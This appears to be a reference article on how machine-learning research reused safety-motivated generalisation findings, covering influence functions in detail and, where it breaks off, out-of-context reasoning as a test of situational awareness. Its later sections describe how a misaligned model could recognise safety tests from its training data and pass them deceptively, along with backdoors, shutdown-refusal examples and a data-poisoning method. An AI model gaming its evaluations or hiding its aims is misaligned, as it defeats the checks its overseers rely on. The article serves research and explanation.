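# How language-model research took up generalisation findings made by AI safety researchers, 2023 to 2026

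## What counts as a safety-motivated finding, and how to tell whether the motive mattered

A language model is a computer program that continues text one word at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far, and picks a likely one. Its developers train it on examples instead of writing rules for its behaviour, and researchers use "generalisation" to mean how it behaves on inputs that differ from those examples.

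AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, and many people in the field worry most about systems more capable than today's. Since 2023, researchers from this field have reported several surprising facts about generalisation: the patterns they found with influence functions (August 2023), out-of-context reasoning (September 2023), the reversal curse (September 2023), emergent misalignment (2025) and subliminal learning (July 2025). Machine-learning researchers with no stated safety purpose then took up many of these results. It is hard to tell whether anyone had to worry about AI risk to find, state or use such facts, partly because people disagree about what safety research is.

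### How a language model learns

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole text is a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make real text more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 after "The capital of France is", the penalty is about 0.69; at 0.9 it is about 0.11. This scoring rewards the model only for predicting later tokens from earlier ones.

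Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A model trained on thousands of recipes will give "oven" a high probability after "preheat the". Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on short statements about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They used thirty facts per group and put each into thirty different wordings. Because no such person appears in the pretraining text, a correct answer about her has to come from the fine-tuning.

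The same sentence could also go in the prompt. The model can then answer questions about Barrington with no change to its weights, but it loses the information when the conversation ends. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they call learning by changing the weights in-weights learning. The two generalise differently. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) studies transformers, the network design behind most language models. Its experiments suggest that transformers have a built-in tendency to treat a new case in the prompt by its resemblance to the examples given, whereas large models pretrained on language rely more on a general rule. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) proposes a simple theory of when each kind of learning prevails, in which a gate chooses between a predictor that uses the weights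 and one that uses the prompt. The gate selects the prompt predictor when training data are too scarce for the weights to be useful, provided that training included enough varied examples in which the prompt helped. More training can switch the model back to the predictor that uses the weights.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, the developer might have a large model write solutions to ten thousand school arithmetic problems and then train a small model on those solutions.

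Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (natural language processing), describe generalisation roughly as successfully transferring knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. For decades researchers tested it by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the rest. A model might train on some sums of two-digit numbers and be tested on others. Models became very good at this, but a run of studies then found that the same models failed when the test data differed systematically from the training data, as five-digit sums would. The safety findings belong to this second kind of test. They include failures to carry over something that any person would, and cases where a model carries over something that nobody meant to teach it.

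### Recognising safety work

AI safety has no agreed definition. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They add that many safety researchers would endorse this definition but do not follow it in practice, since researchers often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal even though it easily meets the definition.

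People who sort papers by the thousand use other tests. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts by main topic and counts robustness and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) has a language model sort papers under a narrower definition, built around highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It rightly calls its definitions the "main design decision", since a paper on why a model answers a question in one direction only might well count as safety under the broader definition and as general machine learning under the narrower one. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) would judge work by whether it improves safety more than it improves general capability. Motives count for little on that test, and the paper warns of teams who cite their own pure motives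 as a reason to race ahead.

The most direct attempt to classify papers by motive is the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel (2020) assembled for donors and researchers. TAI means transformative AI, which would bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The full criteria appear in *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), which used the database as one of eleven classification exercises for language models. A paper counts if concern about transformative AI directly motivated it and it has substantive content on that subject, but not if somebody would probably have written it anyway. The criteria describe judging motivation as "inherently subjective". On this exercise, paid crowd workers scored 0.609 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed papers and false alarms, compared with an average of 0.735 over all eleven. GPT-3 scored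 slightly higher than the workers, at 0.656. The workers were not specialists, so their low score is little evidence about experts, but it suggests that an outsider cannot easily infer a paper's motive from its title and abstract.

Outsiders have only a few public signs of motive to go on, and the reversal curse paper shows that these can conflict. In the acknowledgements, Berglund and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for part of the money, the Center for AI Safety for hardware, and SERI MATS, a fellowship programme that trains alignment researchers, for extensive support. Two of the researchers also carried out an information hazard review, a check on whether publication could help someone do harm. But in the introduction's section on why the result matters, the team cites the model's failure at basic logical deduction and at picking up a common pattern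 in its training data, and does not give AI risk as a reason.

Researchers' descriptions of their own work can hide or exaggerate an interest in safety. Riedel and Deibel wanted to include researchers at institutions where talk of transformative AI would seem "too weird", so they did not require explicit mention of it. In the discussion under their post, Riedel acknowledged that a paper with plenty of explicit safety talk might also mislead a non-expert into seeing a connection that was not there. Some descriptions name both interests, as when Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, calls his subject relevant to both generalisation and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.

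A stated motive has a further weakness, which is that one experiment can serve several. When Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on generalisation, they sorted the motives into practical, cognitive (does the model generalise like a human?), intrinsic (did it really learn the task?) and fairness. AI safety in the sense of catastrophic risk has no category of its own. They relied on the motives that authors gave, and noted that the same question often suits more than one. An author who writes for an NLP conference has every reason to pick a motive from that list, and can do so after the results are in. (The choice isn't necessarily dishonest. People often have two reasons for doing something.)

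Funding and affiliation are better evidence about a researcher than about a particular experiment. A grant may cover a researcher's whole year, including side projects. Berglund and colleagues also received credits from OpenAI's research access programme, which nobody would take as proof of a safety motive. Riedel pointed out that laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind focus partly on safety and do a great deal of other research. Relying on affiliation can also produce odd results. One commenter on the database noticed that it included a paper called AugMix but left out another from the same year, with the same first author and four times as many citations. The main difference he could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

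Fellowships raise the same problem in a milder form. A place on a programme like SERI MATS is good evidence that someone took AI risk seriously enough to apply, or at least wanted to work among people who did, but it doesn't show that this concern prompted a particular experiment. Safety funders also now pay for fairly general science. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provided the Alignment Journal's first-year funding, and *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* (2026) lists generalisation and learning theory within the journal's field. The journal assesses what a paper adds to the understanding of AI, and under its scope statement "mere relevance or token connection is insufficient".

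### What counts as uptake

Uptake here means later use of a finding by other researchers. Citation counts are a poor measure of it. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the citations in 1,746 papers from the main NLP conferences of 2025. In about 60% of citations, the citing paper merely mentioned the earlier work. In 21% it drew support from that work, and in 19% it set itself against it. The study also had six language models fill in missing citations, and they chose papers that were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those the human authors had chosen. If researchers let such models draft their related-work sections, famous findings will gather citations from people who have barely looked at them.

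*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) offers an older but more relevant scheme. It distinguishes seven functions of a citation, including background, motivation, use and extension, and separately records whether the citation was essential to the new paper or only positioned it in the literature. Of the 1,969 citations labelled by hand, 1,021 were background. Citations for use were essential in 98% of cases, compared with 7% for motivation. Reading these labels too literally would be a mistake, because a paper whose whole purpose is to explain a strange result may cite that result only as its motivation.

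For findings about generalisation, five kinds of uptake cover most cases:

- Background citation. A survey of chatbots names the reversal curse in a list of known weaknesses and moves on.
- A puzzle to explain. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) looks for the cause in the equations that govern how weights change during training.
- A fault to repair. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) takes the reversal failure as a motivating example and improves fine-tuning by adding further versions of the training data.
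- A test for new models. A team with a new network design trains it on facts in one order and asks about them in the other.
- A tool. An engineer uses influence functions to look for the training documents behind a wrong answer.

The survey, the new design and the engineer are made-up examples. One paper can do several of these things, and a repair is often also an attempt at explanation.

### Origin, statement and reuse

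The question "Did the safety motive matter?" combines three questions that need separate answers. This division is original to this reference.

A finding is safety-motivated in origin if a safety concern caused the experiment to be run. This can mean that the team would not have run it otherwise, or that nobody would have for some years. An author's account of how the work began is evidence about the team. The best evidence on whether others would have run it is independent discovery. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, for example, found the reversal curse in their own work, and the two reports of it appeared within days of each other. Riedel and the commenter on his database disagreed over how much it should matter that others would have done the work anyway. Riedel was inclined to drop robustness papers that would have appeared without safety concerns. The commenter accepted that similar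 papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to hold that against them.

One test is whether someone can state and measure the result without safety terms. A reader can check this by rewriting the main claim for someone who has never heard of AI risk and seeing whether anything is missing. The answer can be a matter of degree. "Accuracy fell to zero when the question came in the other order" loses nothing, whereas a claim about harmful answers still needs someone to judge what is harmful, though that person needs no view on AI risk.

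We can judge whether later users of a finding need the safety motive by looking at what they did with the finding and the reasons they gave, though users who don't mention safety may still care about it.

A safety motive can matter to a finding's origin without mattering to its content or to every later use. In an invented example, a safety team fears that a model could learn details of its own tests from documents in a language the testers don't read. The team fine-tunes a model on five hundred made-up facts in Finnish and asks about them in English. The model correctly answers 80% of the questions about people and 5% of those about numbers. The team ran the experiment because it feared a model could game its tests, so the motive mattered to the finding's origin, at least for this team. The result is a pair of accuracies, which anyone can state without mentioning that fear. A translation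 company could use the gap to decide which documents to supply in both languages, without sharing the team's concern. The motive still matters to an auditor who uses the method to check whether a model has absorbed a secret safety exam.

Suppose instead that the team had measured how often the model concealed what it knew when it thought a question was a test. The claim would then depend on ideas about deception and testing from safety research, although the company could still copy the fine-tuning recipe. Or suppose the translation company had run the first experiment for commercial reasons, and the auditor had found it a year later. Safety would then have played no part in why the experiment was run or how the finding was stated, but it would be the auditor's whole reason for reusing it.

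## Influence functions on large language models, from August 2023

The earliest of the five findings came from *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Grosse, Bae and colleagues at the University of Toronto and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They estimated which training texts had done most to make a model's answer likely. They used the influence function, which estimates how a model's output would change if its developers added one more example to the training data. The statistician Frank Hampel published the idea in 1974. Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017 and used it, among other things, to find wrongly labelled training examples. The technique therefore long predates its use in AI safety research, and Grosse and colleagues contributed by applying it to larger models.

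### Deriving the formula

A developer could measure a document's influence exactly by retraining the model with one extra copy of the document and comparing the two models. This would require a full training run for each document. An influence function instead estimates the result from the existing model.

Write θ for the model's weights and L(z, θ) for its loss on a training text z, which is the negative log-probability of the text. Training on n texts looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss J as small as possible:

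J(θ) = (1/n) × [L(z₁, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Now add a new text z with a small weight ε. The best weights shift to θ*(ε), which minimise J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). At a minimum the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each weight) is zero:

∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights move. The last expression gives the direction in which the new text would push the weights. To find the effect on an answer, let f(θ) be the log-probability of that answer given its prompt (together they make up the "query") and apply the chain rule:

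influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

One extra copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/n, so the estimated change in the answer's log-probability is the influence divided by n.

An invented model with two weights and 1,000 training texts shows what each part does. Suppose the gradient of the answer's log-probability is (1, 1), so raising either weight makes the answer more likely. Text A has a loss gradient of (−3, −1) and text B has (−1, −2). If we ignore H, a text's score is the dot product of its loss gradient and the answer's gradient, with the sign reversed. A scores 3 + 1 = 4 and B scores 1 + 2 = 3, so A looks more influential. Now suppose the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second, so that H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its inverse has 1/4 and 1. A then scores 3/4 + 1 = 1.75 and B scores 1/4 + 2 = 2.25. A falls behind because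 it mostly affects the first weight, and changing that weight raises the loss on the other training texts more steeply. An extra copy of B would raise the answer's log-probability by about 2.25/1,000, or 0.00225.

For a model with 52 billion weights, H has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many for any computer to store. Earlier researchers avoided storing it by using LiSSA, an iterative procedure that approximates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient over what may be thousands of steps. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the procedure starts again for every new query. Before 2023, the largest models studied this way were image models with 300 million parameters.

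### Scaling to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues replaced the iterations with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a method that other researchers had developed to train networks faster. It treats the network's layers as unrelated, which splits the matrix into one block per layer. Even these blocks are far too large, since a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block has 16 trillion entries.

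EK-FAC approximates that block with two much smaller matrices. The first, A, is 1,000 by 1,000 and records how the layer's inputs vary together. The second, S, is 4,000 by 4,000 and does the same for the gradients at the layer's outputs. The block is roughly their Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of S. Since (A ⊗ S)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, the computer only has to invert the two small matrices. The eigenvalue correction then keeps the main directions found from A and S, but measures the curvature along each one again from data. On small networks and on a language model of 810 million parameters, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster when there were several queries. Both were more accurate than multiplying the raw gradients together.

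The remaining problem was computing the gradients of the training texts. Computing one for every text in the pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining, which ran to millions of dollars in 2023, and a naive search would repeat the computation for each query. The team tried two ways to avoid this. One was TF-IDF filtering, a standard method from document search, which kept the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. It takes little compute, but it discards texts that resemble the query in meaning but not in wording.

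Query batching avoids that bias. A training text's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so the team computed it once and compared it with the gradients of many queries held in memory. To fit the query gradients in memory, they compressed each gradient matrix to rank 32, with negligible error. In most experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens each, only a fraction of the corpus.

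### What the scores approximate

The derivation assumed that training had reached a single lowest point of the loss. In practice, developers stop earlier, and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well. H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Several studies had already found influence functions inaccurate on modern networks. In 2022, Bae, Grosse and others traced most of the error to these two problems and argued that the formula still estimates a well-defined quantity, the proximal Bregman response function.

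To define it, start from the final weights θˢ, finished or not, and look for nearby weights that minimise

(change in the model's outputs on the training data) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term, a Bregman divergence, grows as the outputs move away from their present values. The last term penalises movement of the weights themselves, and the damping constant λ sets how heavily. So the function describes how the trained model would shift to fit z slightly better while changing as little else as possible. Its derivative has the same form as before:

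−(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a simplified curvature matrix computed by treating the model's outputs as linear in its weights near θˢ. It never has negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse. In the two-weight example, if G equals H and λ is 1, the curvatures 4 and 1 become 5 and 2. Text A then scores 1.1 and text B scores 1.2.

An influence score estimates the effect of a small adjustment to a finished model, not what the model would have become if it had never been trained on the text. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this. They expect to miss changes in which many parts of a network reorganise together, and they did not test how well the response function tracks the training effects they care about. They also list narrower limits. They computed influences only for pretrained models, although the assistant's answers they studied came from a larger, fine-tuned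 one. They also considered only the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

### What the influential texts looked like

The team studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For most queries the highest influence scores followed a power law, with a few texts far more influential than the rest but no single text dominating. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 means that adding the text would multiply the answer's probability by e, about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare on the largest model, and none of the eight queries plotted for it had a text above 1. The answers therefore seem to draw on a great many texts. Famous quotations were the exception. For the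 opening of *Anna Karenina* or the Gettysburg Address, the top 100 texts all contained nearly the same passage.

Larger models drew on texts that resembled the query in subject and theme. In the paper's best-known query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys life and learning. The smallest model's top 20 texts all shared short strings of words with this exchange but little else, and one discussed Anglican bishops after the American Revolution. The largest model's top text was a story in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The contrast was similar for a school arithmetic problem about selling clips. The smallest model's match was a legal document about the clips that hold up a lift, while a high-ranking match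 for the largest was a worked calculation of an average number of friends.

The researchers chose these examples, and they excluded texts whose influence came from only a few tokens, without knowing whether those scores were errors. The cross-lingual test is cleaner, though it covers only two queries. The researchers took the ten most influential English texts for the shutdown query and for a query about what water is made of, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and scored the same English texts again. The scores fell to almost nothing for the smallest model but rose steadily with model size, which suggests that larger models store more of what they learn in a form that several languages share.

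When the assistant played a hostile AI, such as one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, the most influential training texts for the largest model were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of powerful AI. Grosse and colleagues take this as support for imitation over genuine planning. They consider it only weak evidence against planning, because a model could learn a skill from thousands of texts without any one of them ranking near the top.

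### The effect of word order

The result that later researchers would find most useful came from a factual query with the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the completion "George Washington". The highest-ranked texts consistently mentioned the presidency before they mentioned Washington. To test this, the team wrote sentences about fictional things. They changed the prompt to "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the completion to "Zorald Pfaff". They then computed the influence each sentence would have if it were added to the training data, without training on any of them.

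Sentences kept a high influence score through various rewordings as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the score dropped sharply, and deleting the words about the presidency did not change this lower score. The remaining influence therefore came only from the string "Zorald Pfaff", not from his office. The pattern was the same for gleem, a made-up substance composed of hydrogenium and oxium. The abstract describes a decay "to near-zero", which slightly overstates the drop for the whole sentences but is fair for the fact they state.

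The effect also appeared in translation. When the query was to translate an English passage into Mandarin, most of the top 100 texts by influence put the English first. Reversing the order cut their influence by at least a factor of ten, according to the paper's text. In the one example printed in full, however, influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, and Mandarin text on its own scored 0.020.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that word order matters because a model processes words it has already read from its lower layers upwards, but forms the details of the next word in its upper layers. Training on a text that begins with "George Washington" updates how the lower layers represent him, but doesn't train the upper layers to produce his name as an answer. Since the layers don't share weights, what the lower layers learn may not carry over to the upper ones. The team warns that this finding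 concerns influence scores, which are local estimates, and that over a full training run models might learn to generalise across word orders in ways these estimates miss. A month later, Berglund and colleagues reported the matching failure in models they had trained, and called it the reversal curse.

### Where risk enters the argument

Grosse and colleagues give AI risk as their reason in the first sentence of the abstract, where they write of understanding a model in order to "mitigate the associated risks". In the introduction, they list present harms such as social bias, leaks of private data and misinformation, followed by the longer-term risks of powerful AI systems. They ask whether a model that begs a user not to shut it down is splicing together passages from its training data or drawing on a detailed picture of the world.

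"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" argues that many different processes could produce the same output, so reading outputs cannot establish which one did. Its extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model gives the answers that its users associate with a harmless assistant but does not share human values. The paper calls this "very unlikely with current-day models" but hard to rule out directly. Knowing which training texts influenced an answer would provide further evidence.

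This is good evidence that safety was part of why the project began, and it explains the choice of several queries. It is weaker evidence about the word-order effect, which the team noticed along the way in a query about George Washington, and which can be described without mentioning risk. Other groups were also trying to reduce the computation that influence functions require before 2023, without needing the deceptive-alignment example as motivation, though this doesn't show whether they would have looked at word order.

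### Using the method to study reasoning

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied almost the same method to a different question. They asked whether models that solve simple maths problems retrieve the answers or apply a procedure, since test problems often appear in pretraining data and a correct answer may be memorised. Their introduction discusses benchmarks, contamination and "genuine understanding", and does not give AI risk as a reason for the work.

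The team used EK-FAC on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to rank 5 million pretraining documents by influence for each of 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though many of the intermediate answers appeared elsewhere in the sample. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. The top 100 documents included code or mathematics showing how to calculate a slope for 16 of the 20 slope questions on the smaller model and all 20 on the larger.

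Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from documents that demonstrate them. The main objection, which they raise themselves, is that they searched only 2.5 billion tokens and may have missed rare documents that really matter for reasoning. They think this unlikely, because the top documents were plainly relevant and because control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the same correlations. They suggest that developers selecting data may do better to collect varied demonstrations of procedures than to cover every case.

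### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly don't work on these models. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on small datasets where they thought they knew which training examples the methods should find. In the first test, the data mixed harmful instructions with ordinary ones, and the methods had to trace a harmful reply to the harmful examples. In the second, they had to match a test item to training items of the same class, such as the same emotion or the same kind of grammatical change. The third test used backdoors, which are trigger phrases that make a model misbehave, and the methods had to find the training examples with the same trigger.

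The team compared three influence methods with a simpler one, RepSim, which looks for training examples that produce similar internal activations. Accuracy here is how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind. These are the figures for Llama 2:

| Test | Three influence methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 harmful and 20 ordinary examples | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 20 harmful and 230 ordinary examples | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
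| Emotion classes | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar classes | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic classes | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

The result in the second row is worse than guessing, since a random pick from 250 examples would be harmful 8% of the time. This is possibly because a few ordinary examples with very large gradients came top for almost every query. When Ruis and colleagues examined the top of their rankings, they divided their scores by the size of each document's gradient, but the formula Li and colleagues give has no such step. RepSim was also weak in the same row, where it found only 51.3% of the harmful examples near the top of its ranking for Llama 2 and 16.1% for Mistral.

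Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is approximation error. They argue that a fine-tuned model's Hessian has low rank, so its inverse after damping is close to I/λ, a multiple of the identity matrix, and the method does little more than compare raw gradients. This fits their results, in which methods with and without the Hessian scored much alike. But low rank alone doesn't justify the approximation, which also requires the curvature to be small compared with the damping. In a direction with curvature 4 and damping of 0.1, the true inverse is about 0.24, but the approximation gives 10. A low-rank Hessian can have a few directions like this, and they may be the important ones.

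The second explanation is that the formula assumes a fully trained model, but it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. As training went on, the influence methods gave unstable results, while RepSim stayed accurate.

The third explanation, which Li and colleagues regard as the most basic, is that influence functions measure changes in weights, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ordinary data moved its weights a distance of 0.13 and barely changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on harmful data moved the weights the same distance, but compliance rose by about 90 percentage points. This doesn't count against the formula in the way they suggest, because an influence score multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the query. The score therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size,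 so two changes of equal size can have very different scores.

A larger gap between the two sides is that Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC, and they studied fine-tuning, which Grosse and colleagues had set aside as harder to analyse. They also assumed that the examples of the right kind were the influential ones. They checked this only in the class tests, by retraining on the examples each method had picked, and RepSim's picks did better on emotion and grammar. Ruis and colleagues ran their own retraining check on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest hurt accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random or by gradient similarity. They don't present this as a reply to Li and colleagues, but it is evidence against concluding that influence functions fail in general.

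In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly, on pretraining. They picked a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence they could find that contained it. They then trained one small model on the full data and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the construction, the removed sentences must have taught it, and a good influence method should find them.

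For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, compared with 100% for a keyword search. Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model with "The boy hurt himself". Results were worse for facts, where at most 35% of top-ranked sentences mentioned both of the things that the fact connects. But removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so they were a poor standard for judging the rankings there. The method closest to EK-FAC was the most consistent overall, and comparing raw gradients was consistently the weakest. For pretraining, this goes against the first explanation of Li and colleagues. For fine-tuning, Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work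 in which the two approaches often performed equally well.

Influence functions usually seem to find relevant text in pretraining data and seem much less reliable on fine-tuned models, but the evidence for this is limited. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models no larger than GPT-2 medium, on at most 5.6 billion tokens, with a single random seed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which examines fine-tuning, cites several studies, including one by Li and colleagues, in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

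### Training-data attribution up to 2026

Researchers call the wider field training-data attribution, and much recent work in it tries to reduce the computing resources needed. TrackStar (Chang and colleagues, 2025) compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how the gradients vary together. It was the best method for facts in tests by Sindlinger and colleagues. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a separate text encoder to reproduce the rankings that gradients would give. *dattri-LLM* (2026) packages attribution methods as a software library for large models.

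Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the original question in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They take a text that the model has generated, adjust the model both towards it and away from it, and measure how the loss on each training text changes. This description involves no Hessian. Their abstract gives governance, accountability and data provenance as reasons for the work. These overlap with safety, broadly defined, but are far from the concern that a model might hide its aims.

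The introduction by Sindlinger and colleagues moves further from the original motive, listing debugging, choosing training data, and crediting and paying data owners. Because methods disagree, payment gives people a reason to care which one is used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses influence functions to study how models generalise grammar, with a retraining check that took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Its ethics statement describes this use as "removed from potential harms such as data poisoning".

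Li and colleagues fall somewhere in between. In their introduction, they justify the work mainly on the grounds of data quality, better performance and clearer explanations. They also mention alignment and the need to find adversarial examples, and two of their three tests concern harmful behaviour. None of this requires a view about advanced AI, since a company with an ordinary customer-service chatbot would want to find the same examples.

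Some of the newer work stays close to safety research. *Concept Influence* (2026), which uses interpretability to improve attribution, cites the 2025 paper on emergent misalignment and a method that uses influence functions to make models less toxic. Attackers can also use influence functions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* describes Infusion, a 2026 method that uses them to choose and alter training examples so that a model learns something its developers did not intend. Infusion worked reliably only on image models, and its effects on language models faded with longer training.

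## Out-of-context reasoning as a test for situational awareness, September 2023

Developers test a language model for dangerous behaviour before they release it. Papers, code and social media posts describe how such tests work, and many of these documents end up in the pretraining data of later models. A model could therefore recognise a test it had only read about and give the answers needed to pass, even if it was unsafe. In *Taken out of context*, published a month after Grosse and colleagues' influence-function study, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tried to measure one ability that this would require. All seven researchers who reported the reversal curse later that month worked on the paper, along with Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI.

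### How a model could pass a test without being safe

The danger arises when a model is misaligned, meaning it has aims its developers did not intend, and its testers underestimate what it knows about its own situation. Such a model might exploit a weakness in the test, for example by writing what human graders find convincing instead of what is true. It might also behave well until the test is over and then stop, which is the deceptive alignment that worried Grosse and colleagues. In both cases the developers would see a good score and have no reason to look further. Berglund and colleagues call these "silent failures" of safety tests.

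Out-of-context reasoning is harder to guard against than memorised answers, because the training document that helps the model may contain no test questions. A paper explaining how graders mark a test could be enough, if the model connects the paper with the test even though the prompt mentions neither.

The team calls a model situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

- It knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like itself.
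- It can recognise which of these stages it is in.
- It knows that these facts apply to itself.

Philosophers call the last kind of knowledge self-locating. Suppose Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He knows this, but he won't look for the medicine until he realizes that he might be Brad Pitt.

An appendix offers a formal version. A model M knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" to every wording of the question whether the proposition is true. For a reward function R, which scores an output y to a prompt x, the self-locating condition is:

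if M knows that ŷ = argmax_y R(y | x), then M(x) = ŷ

Under this formalisation, a situationally aware model gives the highest-scoring answer whenever it knows which answer that is, so knowledge alone isn't enough. A model that recognised a safety test and knew what the graders wanted, but gave an honest, lower-scoring answer, would not count as situationally aware. The team doesn't claim the formalisation is good, and the experiments don't depend on it.

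### Defining the ability

Berglund and colleagues thought that models like GPT-3, before training as assistants, had at best weak situational awareness. To forecast when stronger awareness might appear, they wanted a component of situational awareness that small models already have to some degree and that grows steadily with model size.

The team chose to test for what it calls sophisticated out-of-context reasoning. A model does this when a training document d influences its output M(x) on a prompt x, and x and d are related in a way nobody could see without understanding both. For example, d might be a paper that describes a labelled dataset without quoting from it, and x an unlabelled item from that dataset. A model that uses the paper to guess the label has reasoned out of context. The team does not define "sophisticated" rigorously, and accepts that nearly everything a language model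 does relies to some degree on information outside the prompt.

The team also excluded chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If a model had to write "this looks like the test from that paper", its overseers could read that and step in. A researcher interested only in generalisation might well have let the model write out its reasoning, so the team's safety motive affected what they measured.

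### Seven invented chatbots

The team fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, each with its own task. Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark gives a country's international calling code. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots doing their tasks. At test time, the prompt named the chatbot and gave it an input, such as "What's the weather like?", without mentioning German. The team calls this a one-hop test because the model needs only one fact from training.

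The team first fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 identical copies of each description. It scored at most 6% on average over the seven tasks, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the team attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

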